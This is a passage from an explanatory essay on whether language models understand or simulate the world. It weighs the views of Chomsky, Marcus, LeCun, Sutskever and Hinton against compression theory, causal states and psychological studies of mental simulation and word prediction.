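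Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison, between models that could process images and the text-only models their developers had built them from. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining something, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four pairs, the models with vision scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best of all the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, while people got 86%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The small gain still counts against the view that adding pictures is enough. Many of the hardest questions required mentally turning or folding a shape, which models may not learn to do from captioned photographs.

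Models that act get a different kind of grounding. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it, which connects the word "delete" to a consequence. They think this weakens the octopus argument. However, the agent usually receives the consequence as more text, and its weights change only if developers later train it on the episode.

### Chomsky and Marcus on explanation

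The linguist Noam Chomsky also objects to language models, because he wants a theory of language to explain why human languages have the properties they do and lack others. For example, English turns "The dog is barking" into a question by moving "is" to the front, and no known language forms questions by reversing all the words. Chomsky believes that GPT-3 would learn a language that did so just as well, and therefore cannot explain why people don't speak one. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, published by the psychologist Gary Marcus in May 2022, Chomsky compares GPT-3 to a physics theory consisting of the words "Anything goes", which is compatible with everything, including what could never happen.

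Marcus agrees, and adds that predicting "blue" after "the sky is" does not explain why a person would say it. He also repeats Chomsky's comparison of describing languages to cataloguing the world's flowers. A catalogue can be complete without explaining why biology produced those flowers and not others.

Most of Chomsky's argument concerns whether GPT-3 is a scientific theory of human language, which is separate from whether it understands anything. A four-year-old understands English without being able to explain why English questions work as they do. Likewise, a system could understand language and still be a poor theory of it. Chomsky's argument does count against inferring from GPT-3's fluency that people must learn language in the same way.

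In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. They altered English text according to rules that no human language follows and trained small models from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. Random shuffling would make text harder for any learner, so the more interesting versions followed a strict rule, such as putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models also had more trouble with these than with the control, though the difference was smaller. The claim that "anything goes" is therefore too strong, but a slight preference for English is far from explaining why human languages are as they are. The experiment does show that researchers can use models to look for an explanation, because they can change the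 training text and see what happens, which they cannot do with a child.

Marcus also argues that GPT-3 lacks understanding, but here he relies on its errors, such as the possibility that it will fail to work out how many pennies are left in a pocket after someone puts in a hundred and takes out three. He treats GPT-3 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a nearly blank slate, and says that success at inferring how language relates to the world would be "enormous evidence" for Locke. By that standard, the much better performance of later models should move him some way towards Locke, unless he can show that they succeed without making that inference.

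### LeCun's arithmetic

Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network used in image recognition, thinks that language models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist he left to start a company, AMI, that builds world models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts its first funding round at a reported $1 billion. LeCun often supports his view with a calculation, which Yang Liang (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Yann LeCun: AI Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence from Text Alone*, sets out. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

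16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each of which takes about three bytes to store:

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.

LeCun estimates that a language model's training text and the visual data a child takes in over four years each come to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that AI can never reach human level by training on text alone.

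The two amounts are about equal, however, so the calculation cannot show that text is the poorer source. Bytes also don't measure what a learner gains. From about the same amount of data, a language model learns far more law and chemistry than a four-year-old, while the child becomes far better at getting a cup out of a cupboard. LeCun's conclusion depends on a further claim, that vision teaches things about objects, space and causes that text mostly leaves out. That claim is plausible, and the low scores for movement in Xu and colleagues' study fit it. But it is about the content of the data, and would be just as plausible if the child had received 10 terabytes.

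Raw bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. A page of 500 words takes up about 1.5 kilobytes at three bytes a word. A child who looks at it for a minute receives 120 megabytes through the optic nerve, 80,000 times as much, whether or not the child can read. In information theory, data carries information only to the extent that the receiver could not already predict it. A token to which a model gives a probability of one half carries one bit of information, even though its three bytes take up 24 bits. Most of what a child sees is predictable too, because a room looks much the same a tenth of a second later. LeCun's figures do not correct for predictability in either text or vision. Even corrected figures would not measure usefulness, since the static on an untuned television is almost wholly unpredictable and teaches nothing, while watching hundreds of cups fall is repetitive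 and may be how a child learns that things fall.

Children born blind are a further problem for the calculation, because they receive almost none of the 100 terabytes and still learn to talk and reason. Yang and colleagues note that people blind from birth learn about the shape, texture and size of things partly from language, although blind participants in one experiment had trouble sorting animals by colour. Blind children are evidence that the number of bytes reaching the eye is not what matters, but they can touch, hear and move, so their learning is no evidence that text alone is enough.

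### Predicting representations

LeCun also wants to change what a system predicts. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict the position of every leaf. A system that predicts pixels has to try anyway, and its errors on the leaves count as much as its errors on a passing car. Zhu distinguishes world models that predict observations, such as the next image, from those that predict a latent representation, a more compact internal description that can leave details out. LeCun's proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, belongs to the latent kind. Its training on video works roughly as follows:

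1. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, the representation.
2. A second encoder does the same for the part that is hidden from the first, which may come later in the video.
3. A network called a predictor estimates the second representation from the first.
4. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the actual second representation, and training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

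The system could make its predictions perfect but useless by giving every video the same representation. To prevent this, developers can make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first and not let the loss change it directly, so training can't easily simplify the target.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, applied this method to more than a million hours of internet video. A classifier using the model's representations correctly named the action in 77.3% of short clips of people handling objects. On kitchen videos, the model's top five predictions included the next action about 40% of the time. Meta then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to estimate how the representation would change after a given movement. To pick something up, the robot uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of movements.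 It chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal photograph, makes the first movement, then takes a new image and repeats the process. In laboratories that were not in the training data, it successfully picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, with people supplying photographs of the intermediate goals.

This resembles what Craik described in 1943, an organism that tries out alternatives on an inner model before it acts. It also relies on prediction, and its developers trained it by reducing a prediction error, as they would a language model. LeCun therefore disagrees with the developers of language models about what a system should predict and what data it should learn from, not about prediction itself.

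His argument about data is stronger than his argument against predicting tokens. The leaves are a problem because nobody can list every possible next image and give each one a probability. A language model can do this for the next token because its vocabulary is finite. It also forms internal representations as it makes its prediction, and nothing in the training method prevents these from being as abstract as V-JEPA 2's. Unlike V-JEPA 2's, its loss depends on the exact token, so it has to learn a writer's choice between "big" and "large" as well as the size of the suitcase.

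## The case that good prediction requires understanding

LeCun wants AI systems to predict something other than text, but Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton think that predicting text well enough produces understanding. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and in 1986 he and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could teach a network the meanings of words.

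### Sutskever's detective novel and Hinton's autocomplete

Sutskever gave his best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a model reading a detective novel with a complicated plot and having to predict the culprit's name when the detective announces it on the last page. He argues that a model can only get better at this by understanding more of the story. In his view, text is "a projection of the world", so a network that predicts it well learns about the people and events behind it. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

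Hinton uses the argument against people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. To be really good at predicting the next word, he says, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). In Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton grants that a big table of phrases can make passable predictions, since "chips" so often follows "fish and". But when the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, he thinks a system that does not understand the question will predict that word badly.

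*"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (CBS News, 2023) describes a riddle Hinton gave GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer requires applying a rule about how the paint changes to the current state of the house, but one riddle is weak evidence, as Bennett's four questions were.

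Sutskever also replies to the worry that text leaves too much out. Networks trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like blue. He thinks visual facts leak into text slowly, so a network that reads trillions of words can pick up things that a person, who hears perhaps a billion in a lifetime, has to learn by looking. He grants that vision adds things text does not capture.

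Gelman disagrees with Hinton because he often does something like autocomplete himself. In research meetings he often offers whatever related problem comes to mind, and people find it useful. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels different to him. But his evidence is introspective and concerns useful answers, while Hinton's claim is about extremely good prediction. A sharper objection, from a commenter on Gelman's post, is that Hinton gives no reason to believe that understanding is "the only way". Information theory provides part of a reason to believe it.

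### Prediction and compression

Sutskever says that one of OpenAI's founding ideas was to learn by compressing data, because compressing it really well means extracting "all the hidden secrets which exist in it". The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a predictor gives the next token a probability p, a good code can store that token in

code length = −log₂ p bits.

This is the training loss with logarithms to base 2, so "ceiling" takes 0.74 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.6. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the size of the compressed text is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore compress it into a smaller file.

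Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. The sender keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) give an example that encodes single letters. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and gets the piece from 0 to 0.45. "I" then has a probability of 0.6 and gets the piece from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.27 wide (0.45 × 0.6). The sender transmits a binary number that falls inside the final piece. The more probable the text, the wider that piece is and the fewer digits the number needs. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each letter by checking which piece the number falls in.

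Delétang and colleagues used this method with Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, while the standard formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Chinchilla is evidently good at finding patterns in unfamiliar data, but few people would conclude that it understood the recordings. The program gzip, which mostly looks for repeated strings, compresses Wikipedia to 32.3%. Any compressor can also serve as a predictor, so gzip predicts Wikipedia fairly well without understanding any of it. If compression requires understanding, it must do so only for the patterns that remain after the easy ones have been found.

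The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that good prediction requires understanding. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, even glaring errors barely affect the average. A model that has to guess between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" loses one bit, which is only 0.014 bits per character when averaged over 73 characters. Gwern argues that the last bits are the deepest, because saving them takes common sense, logic and a grasp of other people's intentions. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that did as well.

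Models have since done as well as people. Delétang and colleagues found that a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or about 0.71 bits per character. The human and model figures come from different texts, and Llama 2 had probably seen Wikipedia in training. But *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models directly on the same web text, and people did consistently worse than GPT-2-large. That model has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights, and GPT-2 had given no useful answer in Bender and Koller's bear example.

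A model can evidently beat people at next-token prediction without understanding as much as they do. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, suggest that models may predict better partly because they store more general knowledge, and point out that a model could outpredict people and still be bad at planning. Human-level prediction therefore doesn't establish human-level understanding. The argument that good prediction requires understanding is much stronger when it concerns perfect prediction.

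### Why a perfect predictor needs the state

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, work out what perfect prediction requires. They call everything observed so far a history. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same group if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

They call each group a causal state. They prove that knowing the group is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole history. They also prove that any equally good predictor must keep the groups apart, ignoring histories that have no chance of occurring. Their proofs cover processes whose statistics stay the same over time, but the main reason is simple:

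1. Suppose a system is in the same internal condition after two histories that have different possible futures.
2. It then makes the same forecast after both.
3. The true probabilities differ, so the forecast is wrong after at least one of them.
4. Wrong probabilities cost more bits on average than the true ones, so a better predictor is possible.

A perfect predictor must therefore be in different conditions after the two histories, which means that it carries the information that separates them.

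For example, a set of stories might all begin "The door is closed." The sentence "Someone toggles the door" then appears any number of times. Toggling opens a closed door and closes an open one. Each story ends with "The door is now" and either "open" or "closed". The right word is "open" if the number of toggles is odd and "closed" if it is even. A system can predict the last word perfectly by storing only one bit, which records whether the count so far is odd or even.

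Suppose a system uses a table to look up the last 24 words, which contain the four-word ending and five reports of toggling.

| Toggles | Last word | What the last 24 words contain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | open | five reports and the ending |
| 6 | closed | five reports and the ending |
| 7 | open | five reports and the ending |

The table has to give the same answer in all three rows. If odd and even counts are equally common among the longer stories, its best option is to give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per story. A longer window fails in the same way on stories that outrun it. *What Is a Macrostate?* makes the general point that a method using only the last few values treats histories as equivalent if they differ only further back. The table also grows quickly when the wording varies. If each report could take either of two forms, a table covering twenty reports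 would need over a million entries (2²⁰), even though the state of the door would still be one bit.

This is good support for Sutskever and Hinton. The reports leave out whether the door is open after a toggle, so the system has to work it out by applying a rule of change to a state. That is a tiny simulation in Craik's sense. But the same system would work equally well for a lamp that people switch on and off, and need not contain anything specific to doors. The proof guarantees only that the system has the right structure. That structure matters more to people who think a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts.

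Under the proof, a perfect predictor could also keep the whole history instead of a summary. A language model can do something like this, because it can still use the earlier text, up to some limit. But a model that gives the right last word a high probability in every story must have worked out the state by then, which takes more than keeping the text.

### Where the argument stops

Real models learn from a finite amount of text. If no training story has more than five toggles, a list of six answers, one for each number of toggles from zero to five, achieves the lowest possible training loss. The list has no answer for a story with six toggles. A system that tracks whether the number of toggles is odd or even has the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it.

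Compression seems to offer such a reason, because nobody can decompress a file without the program that produced it. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges, a strict count should include the model:

total size = bits for the model + bits for the text, given the model.

If we count the size of the model plus the size of the compressed data, a short rule beats a long table. But pretraining reduces only the size of the compressed data, so it doesn't penalize a long table that fits in the weights. Delétang and colleagues calculated that, because Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, using it to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia produces a total about 14 times the size of the original.

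Gwern accepts that networks are "lazy" and learn shortcuts first, but argues that no network can memorize every sum on the internet, so at some point an actual procedure for addition becomes the easiest way to lower the loss further. This is plausible for addition, which has endless varied examples, but less so for Sutskever's example of a detective novel. With six equally likely suspects, the culprit's name carries 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6). Spread over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.000026 bits per token, so learning to solve the mystery would lower the loss very little. The model might also name the culprit without following the clues, because it had read the solution in a review or learned that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect. Gwern had similar doubts about whether enough text existed to teach such things, but came to think that GPT-3's success had largely answered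 them.

Another limit comes from predicting one token at a time. Two chess positions can have the same single legal move, because the king is in check, even though the other pieces stand on quite different squares. A system that predicts only the next legal move can treat these positions as one. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that grouping histories by the next observation alone gives the coarsest division, and looking further ahead splits the groups. A predictor that is exact after every history must eventually distinguish the two positions, because they will soon allow different moves. But a language model can use the earlier text, so it may compute the state only when the next token depends on it. Researchers who look for such states inside networks could therefore miss one by looking at the wrong moment.

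Even a model that carries the state may be unable to simulate alternatives. Suppose that in every story a light in the hall is on exactly when the door is open. A model could predict these stories perfectly by using the light to tell whether the door is open. If someone then unscrews the bulb, the model will predict that the door has closed, while a person who pictures the hall will know that it has not moved. *Causal blankets* (2020) states that, in general, causal states are sure to answer questions about what would have happened only if the observations cover the whole system. Text describes very little of any situation. Writers do mention broken bulbs, experiments and regrets, so a language model has some evidence about alternatives, but perfect prediction of the usual stories does not guarantee that it can handle those alternatives. Bennett's rats seem to do more than carry a state,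 since they try out both paths before choosing.

Sutskever says that the model represents the process that produced the text, which includes the writers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a body of text in which half the writers assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose that 80% of those who assert it write formally and 80% of those who deny it write casually. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. Both figures are correct as predictions of what the text will assert, but they are inconsistent as beliefs about the world, and more text of the same kind would not bring them closer. Sutskever accepts something close to this when he says that pretraining teaches a network how a piece of internet text would continue, and that making it truthful takes further training.

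### "It only predicts the next word"

The slogan describes the task that developers set in pretraining, but critics often treat it as a description of the mechanism. *Against LLM Reductionism* finds some truth in phrases like "just autocomplete" but objects that they imply further claims, such as that a model has only memorized its training text and cannot handle anything new. These claims don't follow, because a simple objective can lead to elaborate machinery, as it did in evolution. Hinton told CBS News that writing the learning algorithm was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm then produces complicated networks from the data, and the designers don't really understand how those networks work.

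Evolution sometimes produces a simple heuristic instead of elaborate machinery. Goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is nearly always their mother, and this works unless a person is there when the eggs hatch. A language model may contain both kinds of solution, one for tracking whether a door is open and another for predicting the text of a detective novel. Keller and Eisenmann warn against treating cognition as something a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely. A model might track the door correctly through ten changes but lose count at fifty, as many people would.

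## How far people simulate, and how far they predict

Bennett's contrast depends on people answering everyday questions by simulating, but psychologists have long disagreed about how often they do. Much of the evidence concerns physical scenes, because an experimenter can run a simulation of the scene and compare its output with people's answers.

### Will the tower fall?

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers, each a haphazard stack of ten blocks, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. Everyone rated every tower six times. The researchers compared the ratings with the output of a program that they proposed as a model of what the mind does. It resembles the physics software in a video game, with noise added:

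1. The program takes the true position of every block and shifts it at random, typically by a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side. The shifts represent an observer's uncertainty about where the blocks are.
2. It adds a small push, about as strong as a light tap.
3. It applies rules for gravity, friction and collisions over a very short interval, then applies them again to the resulting positions, and so on.
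4. It records what proportion of the blocks fell.
5. It repeats all this with new random shifts and averages the results.

The program's averages had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, but only 0.64 without the noise. The noise matters most for towers that barely balance. In a simplified example with invented numbers, every block's centre lies 0.1 block widths inside the edge of the block below, so the tower stands. If an observer's estimates of these distances have a standard deviation of 0.2 block widths, each joint has a 31% chance of seeming unstable. If the errors at the tower's nine joints are independent, the whole tower seems stable only about 4% of the time (0.69⁹). One of the towers people judged was balanced this delicately, and they rated it among the least stable.

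With the same settings, the program also predicted which way people thought a tower would fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers. In another experiment some blocks weighed ten times as much as others, and the program's correlation with people's judgements was 0.80, against 0.63 for a version that ignored weight. The most complicated task was to imagine a bump to a table and judge whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor. Here the correlation was 0.89, and it fell to 0.68 if the program ignored obstacles fixed to the table's edges. Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from features such as a tower's height, without any physics. This worked less well in every experiment, and they had to choose new features each time. They estimated from the variation in each person's ratings that people run only three to seven simulations per judgement.

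If one simulation program matches people's answers to several kinds of question, that is better evidence that people simulate than a good match on a single task. But the match is only between answers, and another procedure could produce similar ones. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that general rules about how objects behave might be just as flexible.

Recordings from rats are more direct evidence that a brain can run through events before they happen. Redish's rats had only a few paths to choose from, but in 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported an experiment in an open arena with 36 food wells, where rats had to keep returning to one "home" well. Just before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path from its current position to that well. The sequence predicted the route the rat then took, even when that journey was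 new to the rat, so the cells were not just replaying a memory.

### When a rule is better than a simulation

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate but think simulation accounts for only a small part of their physical reasoning. They give the example of an eel in a closed fish tank. Anyone can tell that the eel will stay there. To work this out by simulation, a person would have to know how eels swim, or invent many ways they might, and check that every run ended with the eel in the tank. A person can instead answer at once by applying the rule that things in a closed container stay in it.

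An experiment by Smith and colleagues, which Davis and Marcus describe, suggests that people do use such rules. People watched a ball bounce around a table and kept guessing which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation matched most of their guesses. But when the layout guaranteed which target the ball would reach first, people gave the right answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

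Response times can also reveal which method someone is using. Schwartz and Black showed people two gears, one with a knob and the other with a groove, and asked whether the knob would meet the groove as the gears turned. A person can imagine the gears turning, which should take longer for a larger turn, or compare two distances along the rims, which should take about the same time whatever the angle. The response times largely matched these expectations. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the turning, while a diagram that looked like a geometry problem encouraged them to compare distances.

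Simulating can also help people answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. In another study that Davis and Marcus review, Schwartz asked people about two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same level. They had to say which glass must tilt further before water pours out. The answer is the narrow one. If the water is 2 cm below the rim, a glass 4 cm across pours at 45 degrees and one 8 cm across at about 27. Of 20 people who answered without visualizing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better.

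Davis and Marcus rely most on people's errors. Asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, people often get even the general shape wrong, but they are much better at placing a bucket to catch it. People also make basic mistakes about balance beams, although a balance beam is a kind of block tower and follows the same physics. An accurate mental physics engine should help with all of these tasks. Davis and Marcus conclude that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone can specify which problems people solve by simulating.

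Defenders of the simulation account reply that many of the errors come from unnatural tests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these errors largely disappear when people see realistic, moving scenes instead of sketches. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* disputes this, reporting that people overestimate how much an object's weight affects how fast it falls even when they can handle the object. Both could be right about different errors, which would support Davis and Marcus's view that people use different methods for different tasks.

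### Simulating part of a scene

Some errors break the rules of probability rather than those of physics. One such rule is that the probability of two events both happening cannot be higher than the probability of either event. A person who estimates probabilities by counting the outcomes of simulations should never break this rule, because the first event occurs in every run in which both occur.

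Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found that people violate the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Sixty people watched short clips in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. On average, they gave a 37% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but a 45% chance that the cannonball would hit it and it would then end up on the grass. Seventy-two per cent of them made the error on average across the eight scenes. Further experiments with other wordings and scenes also produced the error.

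Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, explain the error by proposing that people simulate only what seems relevant. The question about the grass does not mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Let H mean that the cannonball hits the sphere, G that the sphere lands on the grass, and s the probability that someone includes the cannonball. Their estimate is then

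P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H).

Suppose that a hit has a probability of 0.8, and that the sphere lands on the grass 90% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time otherwise. The correct value of P(G), the probability that the sphere lands on the grass, is 0.74. If s, the probability that people include the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, is 0.87, the estimate falls to 0.66. The question about both a hit and a landing on the grass mentions the cannonball, so people always include it and answer 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is higher than 0.66.

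Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 new people and 15 scenes. The best-fitting value of s was 0.87, and the predicted differences between the two answers correlated with the real ones at 0.91. The error appeared mainly in scenes like the original ones, and across all the scenes people correctly rated the two events together as less likely. But some people made errors where the model predicted almost none. The model also takes people's own estimates of P(H) and the other terms as inputs, so it explains how people combine these estimates but doesn't show whether the estimates come from simulation.

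Deliberate simulation may be even more limited. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) asked people to imagine an object continuing to move after it disappeared. People's estimates were accurate for one object, but when there were two, they apparently imagined them moving one after the other instead of together. An earlier version of the paper, *The capacity limits of mental simulation*, reports nine experiments with 313 people.

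This is hard to reconcile with people simulating ten blocks falling at once. Davis and Marcus point out that a physics engine has to calculate the movements of all the blocks in parallel, because a force at one end of a tower can affect the other end. People might judge a tower using a faster, unconscious process, or they might simulate only the block that looks most precarious. Accounts that combine simulation with other methods are now common. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) cites recent evidence that people blend simulation with more abstract reasoning, depending on the task.

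### Simulation without pictures

Simulation in Craik's sense doesn't require a mental picture, though people usually mention one when they talk about simulating. Battaglia and colleagues' program calculates positions and forces, and could answer their questions without drawing a tower. *Chain of Time* (2025) suggests that the same may hold for people.

Mental rotation is the usual evidence that imagery and simulation go together. People take longer to decide whether two drawings show the same shape when one must be rotated further to match the other, as if they were turning it in their heads. Most people also report picturing it turning. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) notes that this leaves open whether the mental picture helps people reach the answer or merely accompanies the process, but argues against a clean split between simulating and picturing, suggesting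 that the two interact in the brain.

People with aphantasia, who have no visual imagery, offer a way to test how far people rely on simulation. In 2010 Adam Zeman and colleagues described a man, MX, who had suddenly lost the ability to picture things. He still performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. When he tried to imagine faces, areas towards the back of his brain were less active than other people's and frontal areas were more active, so he may have used a different strategy. Lachlan Kay and colleagues reported in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate at mental rotation than other people.

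These people may be simulating without pictures or following rules about the shape's parts. Either way, the task doesn't require conscious pictures. Bennett may be right that most of his readers picture a basement, but someone who pictures nothing can still work out that there is a ceiling. So a language model's lack of pictures would not prove that it cannot simulate.

### The bat, the ball and Tom W.

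Bennett uses the bat-and-ball problem as evidence of a word predictor in people and Tom W. as evidence of a simulator. Psychologists have studied both for other reasons. Shane Frederick included the bat-and-ball problem in the three-question cognitive reflection test, which he introduced in 2005 after giving it to 3,428 people, mostly students. A third got every question wrong, and 17% got all three right. Frederick thought the bat-and-ball problem was hard because people have to suppress the tempting answer of ten cents. He observed that people do far better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more, where the algebra is the same but no easy answer comes to mind.

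In a later experiment on the bat-and-ball problem, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) made people answer quickly while holding something else in memory, then let them think and answer again. Many of those who were right in the end had been right the first time. Andrew Meyer and Frederick (2023) found that many people who answer ten cents keep to it even when simple arithmetic contradicts them. A fast word predictor checked by a slow simulator wouldn't explain very well why quick answers are sometimes right, or why extra time often fails to correct wrong ones. It also isn't clear what someone would simulate in this problem, since they can check an answer by adding two prices.

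In a 1973 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced Tom W., a graduate student with a tidy mind and a taste for corny puns. One group of people ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with a second group's rankings of how much he resembled a typical student in each field, and −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had judged probability by resemblance and neglected the number of students in each field. This error is weak evidence of simulation, because a person can judge resemblance without imagining how a situation would unfold, and a system that had learned only which words go together could do something similar.

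Critics question whether such errors show bad reasoning at all. Most of that argument concerns a related problem about Linda, whose description suggests a political progressive. As Ludwin-Peery et al. recount, 85% of people rated it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Some psychologists blame the wording, since people expect a question to be informative and may answer a slightly different question from the one written. But the error persists in experiments with much stricter wording. How much people neglect numbers also depends on the situation. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues let people draw descriptions of engineers and lawyers from an urn themselves in 1988, people took more account of how many of each the urn contained.

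### Predicting words

People also seem to predict words. They read predictable words faster, and in 1984 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found that the more people expect a word, the weaker the brain's electrical response about 400 milliseconds after it. These findings could mean that readers guess the word in advance, or only that an expected word is easier to fit into the sentence once they read it.

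In 2005 Katherine DeLong and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with sentences about a boy who goes out on a breezy day to fly something. Readers expect "a kite", and their brains reacted when they saw "an" instead, before any noun had appeared. But nine laboratories repeated the experiment with 334 people and did not reproduce this reaction. Context clearly prepares readers for what follows, but how often they predict the exact word is less certain.

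Language models gave researchers a convenient way to measure how predictable each word is. Reading time rises roughly in proportion to a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so a fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 slows readers about as much as a fall from 1/100 to 1/200. Surprisal is also the loss that pretraining reduces, which makes language models look promising as models of human readers. For years, models that predicted the next word better also gave better estimates of how long people would spend on it.

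From about 2022 this relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that models have become too good at prediction. They give two main reasons:

- **Long-term memory.** A model has probably learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so the name hardly surprises it, while many readers don't know this. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, and Llama 3's training text is up to 150,000 times as long.
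- **Short-term memory.** A model can use the exact wording of text from many pages earlier. When a passage repeats, it may give each word a probability close to 1, but people do not speed up nearly as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

Some experiments support this explanation. Models fit reading times better if researchers train them on less text or restrict their access to earlier words. But Oh and Linzen consider the evidence preliminary. They cite a 2025 paper by Thamma and Heilbron in which a more human-like, fading memory made the fit worse. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) add that surprisal from a model's middle layers sometimes matches people better than surprisal from its final output.

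People may still predict as much as psychologists thought, but the reversal means that they do so with less knowledge and a weaker memory than models, and perhaps more broadly. A reader who does not know where Elvis was born may still expect the name of some city, and Oh and Linzen suspect that models spread probability over a narrower range of words.

Prediction does not fully explain reading, either. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and most readers get stuck until they work this out. Language models' surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, implies only a slight delay. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model can track several possible sentence structures at once, whereas a person may commit to one and have to start again if it is wrong. If so, part of the delay is time spent rebuilding the sentence, which surprisal would not capture.

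### Language and reasoning in the brain

Brain research gives Bennett's idea of two systems better support than the reasoning problems do. Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists identify a person's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. These areas respond to both reading and listening, but very little to arithmetic or logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Their abilities show that an adult can reason when most of the language network no longer works. However, they learned these skills before the damage, and may have needed language to do so.

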